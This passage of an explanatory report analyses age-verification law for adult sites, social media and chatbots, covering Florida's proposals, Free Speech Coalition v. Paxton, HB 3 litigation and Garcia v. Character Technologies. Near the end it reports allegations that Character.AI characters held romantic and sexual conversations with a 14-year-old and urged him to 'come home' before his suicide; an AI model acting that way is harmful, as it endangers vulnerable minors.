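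Uthmeier proposes that chatbot operators determine their users' ages and deny certain features to minors. App stores and operating systems would also have duties. Each violation could cost up to $50,000.

With those duties in place, a chatbot app could use an age signal from the phone, but the operator would still need its own way to check the ages of people who use a web browser.

Florida senators had considered an app store bill, SB 1722, earlier in the year. The Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), a non-profit, told a Senate committee that the law should be flexible about where companies establish age, since operating systems and devices can do it as well as app stores. FOSI (2026) also asked how a state could verify ages without building "a surveillance infrastructure that undermines the privacy you are trying to protect". Senate staff raised a legal risk in their analysis of the bill,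 noting that a federal judge had blocked Texas's app store law as a probable violation of free speech.

Uthmeier has responded to the privacy concern by saying that the method of determining age should be privacy-protective, but the proposal doesn't specify which methods qualify. A company could call age prediction privacy-protective because it requires no documents, even though it profiles every user. It could also make that claim about face estimation, which needs a picture of the user but not a name.

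Without a definition, an operator facing a $50,000 penalty would have reason to choose the method easiest to defend in court, which may be the one that collects the most evidence. The law would also need to set an acceptable error rate, because the more private methods often only estimate a user's age.

### The case for and against

Florida officials have defended the Safe Screens Act as protection against sexual predators. Gay (2026) reports in *Florida AG proposes overnight quiet mode and strict limits* that state law enforcement had linked more than 1,000 child predator cases to online chat rooms. Those cases are a serious reason to restrict how strangers can contact children, but they have little bearing on chatbots, where children are talking to software. The chatbot provisions therefore need separate evidence, such as the tests of harmful replies that Florida cites against OpenAI.

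Ambrose (2026) opposes laws of this kind in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. Ambrose argues that many chatbot bills copy measures that have not worked for social media, including age verification and blanket bans, and prefers better parental controls, more transparency and safeguards aimed at documented harms. State lawmakers had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026, and Ambrose warns that companies may face different rules in every state.

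This criticism applies less to SB 482 than to the Safe Screens Act. SB 482's parental controls and self-harm alerts resemble what Ambrose recommends, although its consent rule would have shut out teenagers whose parents refused or never replied. The Safe Screens Act relies more on establishing users' ages, though it would not exclude minors from chatbots altogether.

| | SB 482 | Safe Screens Act |
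|---|---|---|
| Who must check age | Nobody explicitly, but companion chatbot platforms must refuse minors who lack consent | Chatbot operators, with further duties for app stores and operating systems |
| What triggers action | The platform already treats the account as a minor's, or fears a penalty for recklessness | A direct duty to determine users' ages |
| What a minor may still use | Companion chatbots with a parent's consent, and other chatbots freely, apart from AI teaching tools in schools | Chatbots without the restricted features |
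| Maximum civil penalty | $50,000 per knowing or reckless violation | $50,000 per violation |
| Progress | Passed the Senate twice, with no House vote | Announced in October 2026 |

Whether a rule limits the features minors can use or bars them from chatbots entirely also affects adults. Under a rule that only limits features, an operator could give the limited version to everyone who hasn't proved their age. An adult could then still get help with a tax form anonymously, and only people who wanted the restricted features would need an age check. If the rule bars minors entirely, adults would have to prove their age to use the chatbot at all.

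The legislature must pass the Safe Screens Act for it to take effect. Uthmeier cannot introduce bills, so a legislator has to sponsor it for the regular session that begins in March 2027. DeSantis and Perez, whose quarrel contributed to the failure of SB 482, will have left their posts by then. DeSantis's term ends in January, and House Republicans have already chosen Sam Garrison to succeed Perez as speaker.

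The proposal may complicate Uthmeier's lawsuit. In September he asked a judge to bar minors from ChatGPT completely, but less than four weeks later he proposed a law that would let them keep using chatbots with some features removed. OpenAI can now ask why that milder restriction would not be enough for ChatGPT.

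## Texas's age check for adult sites and the Supreme Court ruling

The recent spread of online age checks in the United States began with pornography sites. Louisiana's law took effect on January 1, 2023, and most of the states that followed copied its wording. Texas passed its version, HB 1181, later that year. The pornography industry challenged it, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it 6–3 on June 27, 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. Florida would probably cite that decision to defend age checks for chatbots, but the majority relied on a rule about sexual material that doesn't cover most of what chatbots produce.

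When the Court ruled, at least 21 other states had similar laws. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) counts 25 states with active laws in January 2026. The most recent dated count is from AVPA, the trade association of companies that provide age checks. Its *State laws for adult content* (2026) lists at least 27 states that had passed such laws by September 2026, including Florida. Florida's rule for adult sites took effect on January 1, 2025, as part of HB 3, which also restricts minors' social media accounts.

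### What HB 1181 requires

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 1181* (2023) applies to commercial websites on which more than one-third of the material is "sexual material harmful to minors". Material falls into this category only if it meets all three of these conditions:

- Its purpose is to appeal to a "prurient", or unhealthy, interest in sex.
- It depicts nudity or sexual acts in a way that is patently offensive with respect to minors.
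- Taken as a whole, it has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value for minors.

Lawyers call such material "obscene for minors". Much of it is legal for adults.

The statute doesn't specify how to measure a third of a website, which could mean a third of its pages, its videos or its running time. The threshold also leaves out large sites that host a lot of pornography alongside other material. Reddit has many sexual forums, but state laws of this kind do not cover it, according to *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026). In a 2023 survey of teenagers who deliberately watched pornography, 38% said they did so weekly on social media, compared with 44% on pornography sites.

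A covered site must verify that every visitor is at least 18. It can accept a government ID, a digital ID or "transactional data", such as mortgage, education or employment records. Texas conceded in court that it had not issued a digital ID. The site can do the check itself or hire an outside company. The two sides disagreed about whether the law also allows face scans, and the Supreme Court did not settle the question.

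Neither the site nor the outside company may keep any information that identifies the visitor. But the law sets no deadline for deleting this information and does not expressly forbid passing it to someone else before deleting it.

The Texas attorney general can seek up to $10,000 for each day a site operates without age checks and $10,000 each time a company retains identifying information. If minors get in because a site broke the rules, the penalty can rise by up to $250,000. The law exempts news organisations, as well as search engines, internet providers and cloud services that only give access to someone else's material. Only one legislator voted against the final bill.

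The law also required sites to display health warnings, including one that pornography "is proven to harm human brain development". According to Tech Policy Press' *Supreme Court Ruling Shifts Ground on Online Age Verification and Free Speech*, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the warnings because they forced companies to express the state's opinion. The Supreme Court dealt only with the age check.

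### Why the majority chose intermediate scrutiny

Three courts considered the age check, and each applied a different test. The trial judge, David Ezra, used strict scrutiny and blocked the law, partly because Texas could have encouraged parents to install filtering software. The Fifth Circuit let the age check stand under rational-basis review, which requires only a conceivable, reasonable justification for a law. The Supreme Court used intermediate scrutiny.

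Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, started from *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the precedent that lets a state keep minors from material that is obscene for them. In that case, the Court upheld a New York conviction for selling pornographic magazines to a 16-year-old.

Thomas then argued that a state with the power to keep minors out must also have the power to use ordinary means of doing so, such as asking for proof of age. Texas requires such proof for alcohol, tattoos, fireworks and handgun licences, and most states require shops selling sexual material to check buyers' ages. Thomas concluded that nobody, adult or child, has a constitutional right to see material that is obscene for minors without first proving their age.

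Under this reasoning, HB 1181 directly regulates entering the site without proof of age, which the First Amendment does not protect. The burden on adults is only incidental, so intermediate scrutiny applies. Thomas compared the law with the one in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Court upheld a ban on destroying draft cards even though it stopped protesters from burning theirs.

Thomas also argued that applying strict scrutiny to websites would endanger the ID checks in shops that almost everyone accepts. He counted only one speech restriction that had ever survived that standard at the Supreme Court.

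He also rejected Texas's request for rational-basis review, because that standard would let a state use an age check as a pretext for suppressing speech. Texas conceded that it could not require a sworn statement from each visitor's biological parent, a rule that intermediate scrutiny would block.

HB 1181 passed the test easily. Protecting children from sexual material is an important interest, and gambling sites and online alcohol sellers already used the same methods to verify age. Texas did not have to choose filters, even if they worked as well or better. The state could also leave out search engines and most social media, because a state may deal with one part of a problem at a time.

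The majority spent little time on privacy. Thomas wrote that websites and verification companies "have every incentive to assure users of their privacy", and pointed out that some pornography sites had checked ages for decades. That history shows that some adults will accept a check, but not how many will leave. In *Carded by the Internet*, Lin, Lieu and colleagues tested this with a simulated gambling site and 99 participants, each randomly assigned to one of six methods. A simple checkbox, which does the least to keep children out, had the highest completion rate.

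### The dispute over *Reno* and *Ashcroft*

The Court had applied strict scrutiny to two earlier laws meant to protect children from sexual material online. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), it struck down parts of the Communications Decency Act that made it a crime to send "indecent" messages to minors or display "patently offensive" ones where minors could see them. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), it kept the Child Online Protection Act (COPA, a different law from COPPA) on hold because the government had not shown that filters would protect children less well than the law would. COPA covered commercial websites and defined the forbidden material much as Texas does.

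Both federal laws resembled HB 1181 in that a publisher could avoid conviction by checking ages, but Thomas answered that they were really bans. When the Court decided *Reno*, many publishers had no workable way to admit adults while keeping out minors, and the law in that case also covered material with serious educational value. Under COPA, an age check was only a defence, so prosecutors could charge a publisher who had checked every visitor, and the publisher would have to prove it in court, whereas under HB 1181 the state has to prove that the site did not check.

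Thomas added that the government had conceded in *Ashcroft* that strict scrutiny applied, so nobody had argued the point. The internet had also changed. Two in five American households had internet access in 1999, while 95% of teenagers had access to a smartphone in 2024.

Justice Elena Kagan dissented, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She agreed that minors have no right to see this material and that Texas has a compelling interest in keeping it from them. But she argued that adults have a right to see much of it, and that HB 1181 requires strict scrutiny as a content-based law because it burdens that right based on what the material depicts. She considered the ban on destroying draft cards different because it applied whether or not the person was making a statement.

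She also accused the majority of circular reasoning. She said it had defined adults' right as a right to see the material after an age check, and then concluded that the check did not directly burden that right.

Kagan argued that four precedents supported her: *Reno*, *Ashcroft* and two cases about telephone and cable services. The cable law only restricted the hours at which channels could show sexual programmes, yet the Court applied strict scrutiny and said that laws burdening speech get the same scrutiny as laws banning it. She thought it made very little difference whether a site had to prove, as a defence, that it had checked ages or the state had to prove that it had not.

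Kagan has the better argument about *Ashcroft*, because a website that checked everyone's age would have been in nearly the same position under COPA as under HB 1181. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* also criticises the majority for treating burdens and bans differently, and calls the decision an example of motivated reasoning. Thomas's strongest point is the long acceptance of ID checks in shops, but a clerk who glances at a licence normally keeps no record. As Kagan observed, a website visitor gives a company information about their identity and viewing habits that it could sell, lose to hackers or have to hand over under a subpoena.

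Kagan, writing for the dissenters, thought HB 1181 might survive strict scrutiny if Texas could show that filters and other alternatives were less effective. Texas would also have had to justify details that the majority left open, such as any requirement that a site demand ID even from people who want to see only its non-sexual pages.

### What the ruling leaves undecided

The majority's argument depends on minors having no right to see the material. If they had that right, a state would have no established power to keep them from seeing it, and so no accompanying power to demand proof of age. Thomas accepted in a footnote that a burden on fully protected speech gets the same scrutiny as a ban. Bloomberg Government's *Companies Face Influx of Conflicting Age Verification Laws* notes that the Court did not decide whether age verification is constitutional more broadly. States are now testing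 how far the ruling extends in appeals over social media and other child safety laws.

Most speech on social media and most chatbot conversations are not obscene, even for minors, so a state cannot rely on *Ginsberg* to withhold them from minors. To get intermediate scrutiny for a general age gate on chatbots, Florida would need a different argument, for example that the law is content-neutral or that a chatbot's output is not protected speech.

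The level of scrutiny also affects how much evidence Florida needs. In *Ginsberg*, the Court called it "very doubtful" that New York's claims about harm were accepted scientific fact, but it upheld the law. In 2011, it applied strict scrutiny to a law against selling violent video games to minors and refused to defer to legislators on disputed psychological research. Florida has thin evidence that ChatGPT makes minors lonely or weakens their thinking, which might be enough under *Ginsberg* but would be a serious problem under strict scrutiny.

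The ruling would help a state most in regulating chatbots that produce sexually explicit material, because an age check for that feature alone would closely resemble Texas's. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 581*, a 2025 bill, extends the rules for adult sites to apps and to "artificial sexual material harmful to minors".

### Pornhub's withdrawal

Pornhub, the world's most visited pornography site, responded to most of these laws by blocking everyone who appears to be in the state, including adults willing to show ID. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) lists 23 states it had blocked by May 2026. It blocked Utah in May 2023 and Florida on January 1, 2025, the day Florida's rule took effect. It did not block Texas until March 14, 2024, about two weeks after the attorney general sued its Canadian owner, Aylo, for not checking ages.

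Ohio and Louisiana are the two exceptions. Aylo argues that Ohio's law, as written, doesn't apply to Pornhub. In Louisiana, visitors can use LA Wallet, the state's digital ID, and Pornhub learns only that they are old enough. But companies that complied with age verification laws have reported losing 80% or more of their traffic. That loss and the cost of the checks, which the trial court put at $40,000 or more per 100,000 visitors, give Aylo a commercial reason to oppose such laws. Aylo would prefer phones and other devices to establish age, which would move the work to the companies that make them.

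Thomas described HB 1181 as leaving adults free to use covered sites once they had verified their age. But by the time of the ruling, Texans had been unable to use Pornhub, the best-known site, for more than a year because its owner, Aylo, had chosen to block access in the state. The statute did not require Aylo to do this, but the effect on adults was the same as a ban on the site. A chatbot company could also block access in Florida if it decided that checking every user's age there was too expensive or risky.

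The next two largest sites of this type, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws. Their owner is in the Czech Republic, where American states have difficulty enforcing penalties. Florida has since sued both sites.

### How searches changed

Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, used this difference between Pornhub and XVideos to study how people responded. They analyzed weekly Google search data for four terms from January 2022 to October 2024. For states with a new law, they used a method called synthetic control to estimate how searches would have developed without the law, based on states without such laws whose earlier searches had followed a similar path. The gap between the estimate and the actual searches is the law's apparent effect. They registered their main method in advance, which made it harder to pick a convenient one afterwards.

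| Search term | What it represents | Change over the first three months |
|---|---|---|
| Pornhub | The largest site that complied or withdrew | −51% |
| XVideos | The largest site that ignored the laws | +48.1% |
| VPN | Interest in hiding one's location | +23.6% |
| porn | General interest in pornography | +4.3% |

Together, the first two percentages amount to a fall of around a quarter in total searches for the two sites, because Pornhub started with about three times as many searches as XVideos. Out of 400 searches, roughly 300 would have been for Pornhub and 100 for XVideos before the changes, and about 150 for each afterward.

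Lang and colleagues repeated the analysis with different methods and dates, producing 3,200 estimates. Searches for Pornhub fell and searches for XVideos rose in at least 98% of the relevant estimates. VPN searches rose in only 81%, though the increase was consistent when the researchers counted from the day a law took effect rather than the day it passed. The Phoenix Center, a Washington think tank, published a similar analysis of Google searches for "VPN" and "free porn", partly to replicate the first study. Its author argues that minors are especially good at using VPNs, so the laws may restrict adults more than children. The published version of the first study (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*) gives the same figures for Pornhub, XVideos and VPNs.

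Search data do not measure how many people visited a site. People can reach a site without searching by typing its address or using a bookmark, and people who search for VPNs may never install one. Google also infers location from IP addresses, so it may assign searches by Texans using VPNs to other states, which could exaggerate the fall in Texas. Most importantly, the data do not include ages, so adults could account for almost all of the drop in Pornhub searches.

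### What people did instead

Brown and colleagues avoided some of these problems by using browsing records from about 550,000 computers and phones whose owners had agreed to tracking. The records show visits and time spent, and they place each device in its owner's home area even when the owner uses a VPN. For every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 most used adult sites before the restrictions, the researchers estimate the following:

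- About 50 hours had been on sites that ignored the law, and could continue as before.
- About 30 hours continued on sites that had restricted access, mainly through VPNs.
- About 10 hours moved from restricted sites to sites that ignored the law.
- About 10 hours stopped.

The VPN figure is an inference, because the researchers could not see whether a VPN was running and counted all the time people still spent on restricted sites as VPN use. They also could not see private browsing windows, and 87% of the devices were computers, while Pornhub says about 92% of its American visits come from mobile devices. The split could therefore be quite different for the whole population. The data also end in December 2024, before the Supreme Court's decision and before Florida's rule took effect. If lawsuits force XVideos and XNXX to check ages, fewer hours will continue as before.

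Everyone in the panel was an adult, so the study does not directly measure viewing by minors, which the laws were meant to reduce. Brown and colleagues found two conflicting pieces of indirect evidence about minors. People aged 18 to 24 cut their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs, and teenagers may behave similarly (Australian teenagers report using VPNs to get around their country's social media ban). But viewing on home computers fell more in households with children than in those without, which might mean that some children stopped viewing the sites on the family computer.

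## Florida's social media law and the appeals court ruling

Texas's age check for adult sites survived in court because minors have no right to see the material it blocks. Florida's 2024 social media law, HB 3, keeps children away from speech that is mostly legal for them, so the state needed a different argument. It argued that HB 3 regulates how platforms work, regardless of what people say on them, and a federal appeals court agreed on October 14, 2026. Florida could try the same argument for an age check on chatbots.

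### What HB 3 requires

Florida Statutes' *Social media use for minors* (2024) contains the social media rules. A covered platform must refuse accounts to children under 14, and it needs a parent's consent before giving one to a 14- or 15-year-old. Users aged 16 and 17 face no restriction. Some news reports give the ages wrongly. Rohrer (2026), in *A federal appeals court upholds Florida's social media law*, puts the consent rule at 15 and 16. (A separate part of HB 3 requires adult sites to verify that their visitors are at least 18.)

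The legislature wrote these rules as limits on contracts. A platform may not let a child under 14 enter into a contract to become an account holder, and letting an account holder use the platform counts as making a contract. Florida later used this wording to argue that HB 3 restricts commerce, not speech.

Platforms must also close existing accounts that break the age rules, including any account that the platform treats, when targeting content or advertising, as probably belonging to a child covered by those rules. The account holder gets 90 days to dispute the closure. If a child under 16 asks to close an account, the platform has five business days to do it, or ten if a parent asks. It must then delete the personal information it holds, unless another law requires it to keep it.

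HB 3 doesn't specify how to determine users' ages. As with SB 482, the pressure to check comes from the penalties, which are up to $50,000 for each knowing or reckless violation and up to $10,000 in damages for the child. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, calls HB 3 an "ID-for-Speech law". The statute doesn't mention ID for social media, but a platform might still ask for ID from adults whose age it can't confirm another way.

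The legislature also provided that if a court blocks the parental consent rule, platforms must refuse accounts to 14- and 15-year-olds even with a parent's consent. A lawsuit that defeated only the consent rule could therefore leave those teenagers worse off.

### Which platforms it covers

A website or app counts as a social media platform only if it meets all four of these conditions:

- It lets users upload content or view other users' content or activity.
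- At least 10% of its daily active users under 16 spend an average of two hours or more on it on the days they use it.
- It uses algorithms that analyse data about users to select content for them.
- It has at least one "addictive feature": infinite scrolling, push notifications about the user's account, counts of likes or shares, auto-playing video, or live-streaming.

The law exempts services that do nothing but email or direct messaging.

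An app can meet the two-hour condition even if few of its young users spend that long on it, because the condition covers only "daily active users," defined as people in the United States who used the service on at least 80% of the days in the past year (292 of 365). Suppose a million children under 16 use an app and 200,000 of them open it that often. The app meets the condition if 20,000 of those frequent users average two hours a day, which is only 2% of its young users. The test also has no minimum size, so a small forum with a devoted teenage following could qualify.

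Applying the test requires knowing which users are under 16. A 12-year-old who signed up with a false birth date may count as an adult, so a platform that never checks ages might appear to have too few heavy users under 16 to be covered. The attorney general can subpoena a company's records, but they won't include ages the company never determined.

### Would ChatGPT count as a social media platform?

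ChatGPT users can upload photographs and documents, which fits the literal wording of the first condition. OpenAI would reply that "upload", in a law about social media, means posting something for other people. The word "or" helps the state, because a service that allows uploads can meet the condition without showing users one another's content.

It is unknown whether enough children use ChatGPT for two hours a day to meet the law's condition. In Pew's survey, about three in ten teenagers used chatbots daily, but that figure includes 16- and 17-year-olds and other companies' chatbots, and it doesn't measure hours. Most homework questions take minutes, but the condition covers only children who use the service nearly every day, and only a tenth of them have to be heavy users.

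OpenAI's best argument is that ChatGPT usually writes new answers, while a social media feed uses an algorithm to select existing posts. Even when ChatGPT uses what it remembers about someone to shape an answer, it is usually still writing that answer rather than selecting it. Florida could point to web searches, where ChatGPT does choose among existing pages, but the state would have to show that the choice depends on data about the user.

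The law's requirement for addictive features is less of an obstacle for Florida, because a platform needs only one to qualify. The ChatGPT app can send a push notification when it finishes a task the user set, which probably counts as an alert about account activity, one of the features the law lists. The messaging exemption would not help OpenAI much, because ChatGPT does far more than carry messages between people.

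ChatGPT therefore probably falls outside HB 3, mainly because it generates replies instead of selecting posts. An app with a scrolling feed of chatbot characters made by other users would come much closer to being covered. The attorney general, James Uthmeier, did not bring a claim under HB 3 in the lawsuit against OpenAI. Winning one would not have given him the complete ban on minors he now wants, because 16- and 17-year-olds could still have used ChatGPT, as could younger teenagers with a parent's consent.

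### From the injunction to its reversal

NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another trade group, sued in October 2024, according to MediaPost's *Florida Can Enforce Social Media Restrictions*. Their members include Meta, TikTok and Snap. Judge Mark Walker first refused to block the law because the groups had not shown standing, meaning a sufficient stake in the dispute to sue. They amended their complaint, and on June 3, 2025, he granted a preliminary injunction against the age limits on new accounts and the automatic closure of existing ones. The groups had not objected to closing accounts on request.

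Florida appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, and asked it to suspend the injunction during the appeal. The court granted the request 2–1 on November 25, 2025. Judge Branch wrote the order in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Uthmeier* (Branch, 2025), which Judge Lagoa joined and Judge Rosenbaum opposed. The association then asked the court to hear the appeal sooner (CCIA, 2025).

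A panel of the same court threw out the injunction on October 14, 2026, this time unanimously. Judge Kevin Newsom, who had not taken part in the earlier order, wrote the opinion.

### Why the judges called the law content-neutral

Florida argued that the First Amendment doesn't apply to HB 3 because the law only regulates contracts. TechFreedom, an advocacy group that supported the industry, argued that courts should apply the constitutional test of strict scrutiny because the law singles out the places where ordinary people, especially the young, speak and debate. Walker and the appeals judges all applied intermediate scrutiny.

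In the 2025 order, Branch rejected the contract argument. A state can regulate business in general even when doing so makes speech more expensive, but HB 3 restricts who may speak and read on certain platforms. The judges also accepted that the law burdens adults as well as minors.

To decide whether HB 3 is content-neutral, Branch first looked at how the legislature had defined a platform. The definition depends on features such as infinite scrolling and doesn't refer to any topic. Branch noted that HB 3 also lacks the exemptions for news, sports or entertainment sites found in some other laws. Newsom reached the same conclusion in 2026. The Straits Times' *Florida can enforce state law barring young kids from social media* (2026) quotes his example: "Truth Social is just as likely as Instagram to be affected by HB3."

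The trade groups answered that HB 3 targets "social" subject matter, but Branch replied that people can talk about anything on social media. The groups also pointed out that Disney+ and Hulu use some of the same features but escape the law. Branch treated this as a complaint that HB 3 covers too little, rather than as evidence that it favours some messages over others. The law's purpose also mattered, because Florida said it wanted to stop features that keep children online for longer than is healthy, whatever they are watching.

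Unlike the majority in *Paxton*, these judges assumed that the speech was protected and asked whether the state had singled it out because of its content.

### How they applied the test

HB 3 still had to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. White (2026) reports in *Fla. wins key ruling allowing it to enforce law* that the 2026 panel found the law probably meets both requirements. The interest was protecting minors from social media addiction. On the burden, the judges stressed that HB 3 reaches only platforms that children use heavily and that combine algorithms with at least one addictive feature.

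Walker had applied the same test and reached the opposite result. Classifying HB 3 as content-neutral therefore gave Florida an easier test, but whether the law passed still depended on how closely the judges thought it fitted the problem.

The remedy is the weakest part of that fit, because a 13-year-old loses the whole account, including the ability to post to friends, when the state is concerned with only a handful of features. Florida could have required platforms to turn off auto-play, infinite scrolling and the other features for children. Platforms would still need some way to identify children, but the children would remain free to speak. The existence of that alternative might have been enough to defeat HB 3 under strict scrutiny, but it wasn't under the easier test.

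*Addictive Design*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, points out that calling features addictive in a statute "does not make them so". It suggests that Florida's lawsuit against Meta over Instagram may eventually produce evidence on addiction, because the company has to hand over documents. The Eleventh Circuit decided only what the state was likely to prove, and the trial judge could still find that the features do less harm than legislators assumed.

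### The objections that remain

No judge dissented from the appeals court's October 2026 ruling, but the trade groups still object that HB 3 forces adults to hand over sensitive personal information before they can reach protected speech.

Branch accepted that adults bear a burden but noted that Walker's injunction did not depend on it. The weight of that burden depends on how a platform checks ages. HB 3 leaves that choice to the platforms, so the burden is hard to judge from the statute alone. NetChoice also argues that collecting identity data makes children less safe, because hackers and predators could obtain it.

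The injunction did not address the trade groups' other claims, that HB 3 is too vague and that federal law displaces it. In October 2025, CCIA (2025) welcomed a ruling that allowed the full challenge to continue, including the argument about federal privacy law. The case now returns to Walker's court in Tallahassee. After the October 2026 ruling, NetChoice said it was considering all its options, which include asking the full Eleventh Circuit to rehear the appeal or the Supreme Court to take it.

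### What the ruling offers a chatbot law

Florida can now cite an appeals court decision that a state may restrict minors' access to ordinary, protected speech because of how a service is designed. The decision will help most in defending a chatbot law that is also based on features and doesn't mention what the chatbot says. A rule about push notifications or memory would resemble HB 3. SB 482's definition of a companion chatbot included asking emotional questions, and a challenger could argue that this singles out speech by subject. The Safe Screens Act would raise the same issue if it restricted features by topic.

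The ruling offers less support for Uthmeier's request to bar all minors from ChatGPT. The judges approved a law that doesn't restrict 16- and 17-year-olds, allows younger teenagers with consent, and applies only to platforms where heavy use by children reaches a threshold. The requested order has none of these limits. The state judge in Highlands County doesn't have to follow the Eleventh Circuit on the First Amendment, though its reasoning is likely to carry weight.

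### Enforcement and the case against Snap

Florida's best-known enforcement case under HB 3 is against Snap, the owner of Snapchat. Uthmeier sued in state court in Santa Rosa County on April 21, 2025, before Walker blocked the law. He accused the company of using addictive features and opening accounts for children aged 13 and younger. Snap moved the case to federal court, which denied the state's August 2025 request for an order making the company comply.

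On October 14, 2026, the Eleventh Circuit also cancelled that decision. It held that the case belongs in state court, the same conclusion the judge in the OpenAI case had reached about that lawsuit a month earlier. Uthmeier can therefore ask a state judge for an order against Snapchat, but Snap can argue in its defense that HB 3 is unconstitutional as applied to its own service. That argument is narrower than the one the trade groups made when they tried to block the law in advance.

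The law has been enforceable since the November 2025 order. Uthmeier wrote that day, "HB3 is now the law of the state and will be enforced" (Waagmeester, 2025, *Attorney general will now ‘aggressively enforce’ social media ban on minors*).

Florida can also challenge platform design through lawsuits, as it has with Meta. According to AEI, lawsuits over addictive features typically use negligence, product liability and consumer protection law. Suing over a company's own design choices helps states avoid First Amendment defences and Section 230, the federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Florida makes the same kinds of claim against OpenAI.

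### Georgia's victory on narrower grounds

The day after the Florida ruling, the Eleventh Circuit also lifted an injunction against Georgia's SB 351. The law requires platforms to verify all users' ages, get a parent's consent before giving anyone under 16 an account, and limit the personal data they use to show ads to users under 16. Judge Amy Totenberg had blocked its main provisions in June 2025.

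Newsom also wrote this opinion, but he didn't decide that checking everyone's age is constitutional. Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026) reproduces the key passages. NetChoice had brought a facial challenge, which attacks a law as a whole instead of its use against a particular company. To win, it had to show that the law had a substantial number of unconstitutional applications relative to its legitimate ones. NetChoice named nine websites as examples, including Reddit, YouTube and the blogging site Dreamwidth, but didn't fully list which of its members the law covers. The judges said this was too little information to make the comparison.

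The appeals court also held that Totenberg should not have ruled the phrase "commercially reasonable" age verification too vague, because NetChoice had never made that claim. It found that Section 230 did not block the advertising rule, which concerns what platforms themselves do with personal data.

The two sides also disagreed about cost. Georgia's attorney general, Chris Carr, told the judges that NetChoice's members already check ages in some countries and that the technology is getting cheaper. NetChoice replied that some members could not afford to comply, according to Manins (2026), in *Georgia can limit minors’ social media accounts, judges say*. Both could be right, because Meta, unlike Dreamwidth, can spread the cost over billions of users.

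Other states had supported both laws. In August 2025, Utah filed a brief supporting Florida on behalf of itself, 26 other states and the District of Columbia (State of Utah, 2025). In October, it filed a brief supporting Georgia, joined by 31 other states and the Arizona Legislature (State of Utah, 2025).

### Courts elsewhere, and Bluesky's withdrawal from Mississippi

The Eleventh Circuit's approach contrasts with decisions in Arkansas and Ohio, where federal trial judges struck down parental consent laws in the spring of 2025. Both judges treated the laws as content-based and applied strict scrutiny, partly because the legislatures had exempted certain kinds of site. Florida's drafters avoided that problem by defining platforms by their features. The courts disagree partly because the laws differ, although Walker's ruling shows that judges can also disagree about the same law.

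Mississippi's law goes further than Florida's. It requires platforms to make commercially reasonable efforts to verify the age of everyone who opens an account, and to get a parent's consent for anyone under 18. A trial judge blocked it for several of NetChoice's members, but the Fifth Circuit suspended his order in July 2025. NetChoice asked the Supreme Court to restore the block.

The Court refused on August 14, 2025, in *NetChoice v. Fitch*, without giving reasons. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately that the law was probably unconstitutional under the Court's precedents, but that NetChoice had not shown that the balance of harms favoured blocking it at that stage. A state can therefore sometimes enforce an age check for years while judges decide whether it is legal. Neither this order nor *Paxton* settled whether states may put age gates on social media.

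| | Florida, HB 3 | Georgia, SB 351 | Mississippi, HB 1126 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barred from having accounts | Under 14 | Nobody | Nobody |
| Parent's consent | Ages 14 and 15 | Under 16 | Under 18 |
| Age check for all users | Not expressly required | Required | Required |
| Result on appeal | Injunction thrown out because the law is probably constitutional | Injunction thrown out because NetChoice provided too little evidence | Injunction suspended, and the Supreme Court declined to restore it |

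Eight days after the *Fitch* order, Bluesky, a small social network that resembles X, blocked everyone who appeared to be in Mississippi. The company said it lacked the staff and money to build the checks the law required, and it faced fines of up to $10,000 per violation. It particularly objected to checking every user before they could read or post anything. Pornhub had also left states over age checks, but Bluesky is a general forum, so adults in Mississippi lost access to its conversations about politics, science and other subjects.

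## Character.AI: a ban on minors and the first ruling on chatbot speech

The judges who upheld Florida's social media law assumed that posts and videos are speech. It is less clear whether a chatbot's replies are speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Orlando declined to rule that they were, in a lawsuit against Character.AI over the death of a 14-year-old boy. Later that year the company stopped letting minors chat freely with its characters, although no court had ordered it to.

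### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play a character, such as a fictional hero, a celebrity or a therapist. Sewell Setzer III, who lived in Florida, downloaded the app in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and over. According to the lawsuit that his mother, Megan Garcia, filed in October 2024, he became attached to characters from *Game of Thrones*, some of which had romantic and sexual conversations with him. He spent more time alone, left his basketball team and did worse at school. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. Sewell died by suicide in February 2024, shortly after a last exchange in which one of the characters urged him to "come home".

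Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the app, its two founders, and Google, which had licensed the company's technology. Her claims included negligence, defective design and a breach of the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, which Florida now uses against OpenAI.

The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, mainly on First Amendment grounds. On May 21, 2025, she let most of it go ahead (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, *Order*). At that stage, a judge must assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the order does not establish that the chatbot caused Sewell's death.

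Conway accepted that the company could defend its users' right to receive speech, as a beer seller had once challenged a law on behalf of customers it could not serve. But the company still had to show that the characters' replies were speech. Its lawyers compared them to video game characters and people on social media, but Conway found these comparisons too vague. She wrote that the lawyers had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system that produces a chatbot's text.

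She also relied on a separate opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about how social media companies moderate posts. Barrett had raised the possibility that no human being makes an expressive choice when a company tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and the model decides which ones qualify. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like that example, and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech "at this stage".

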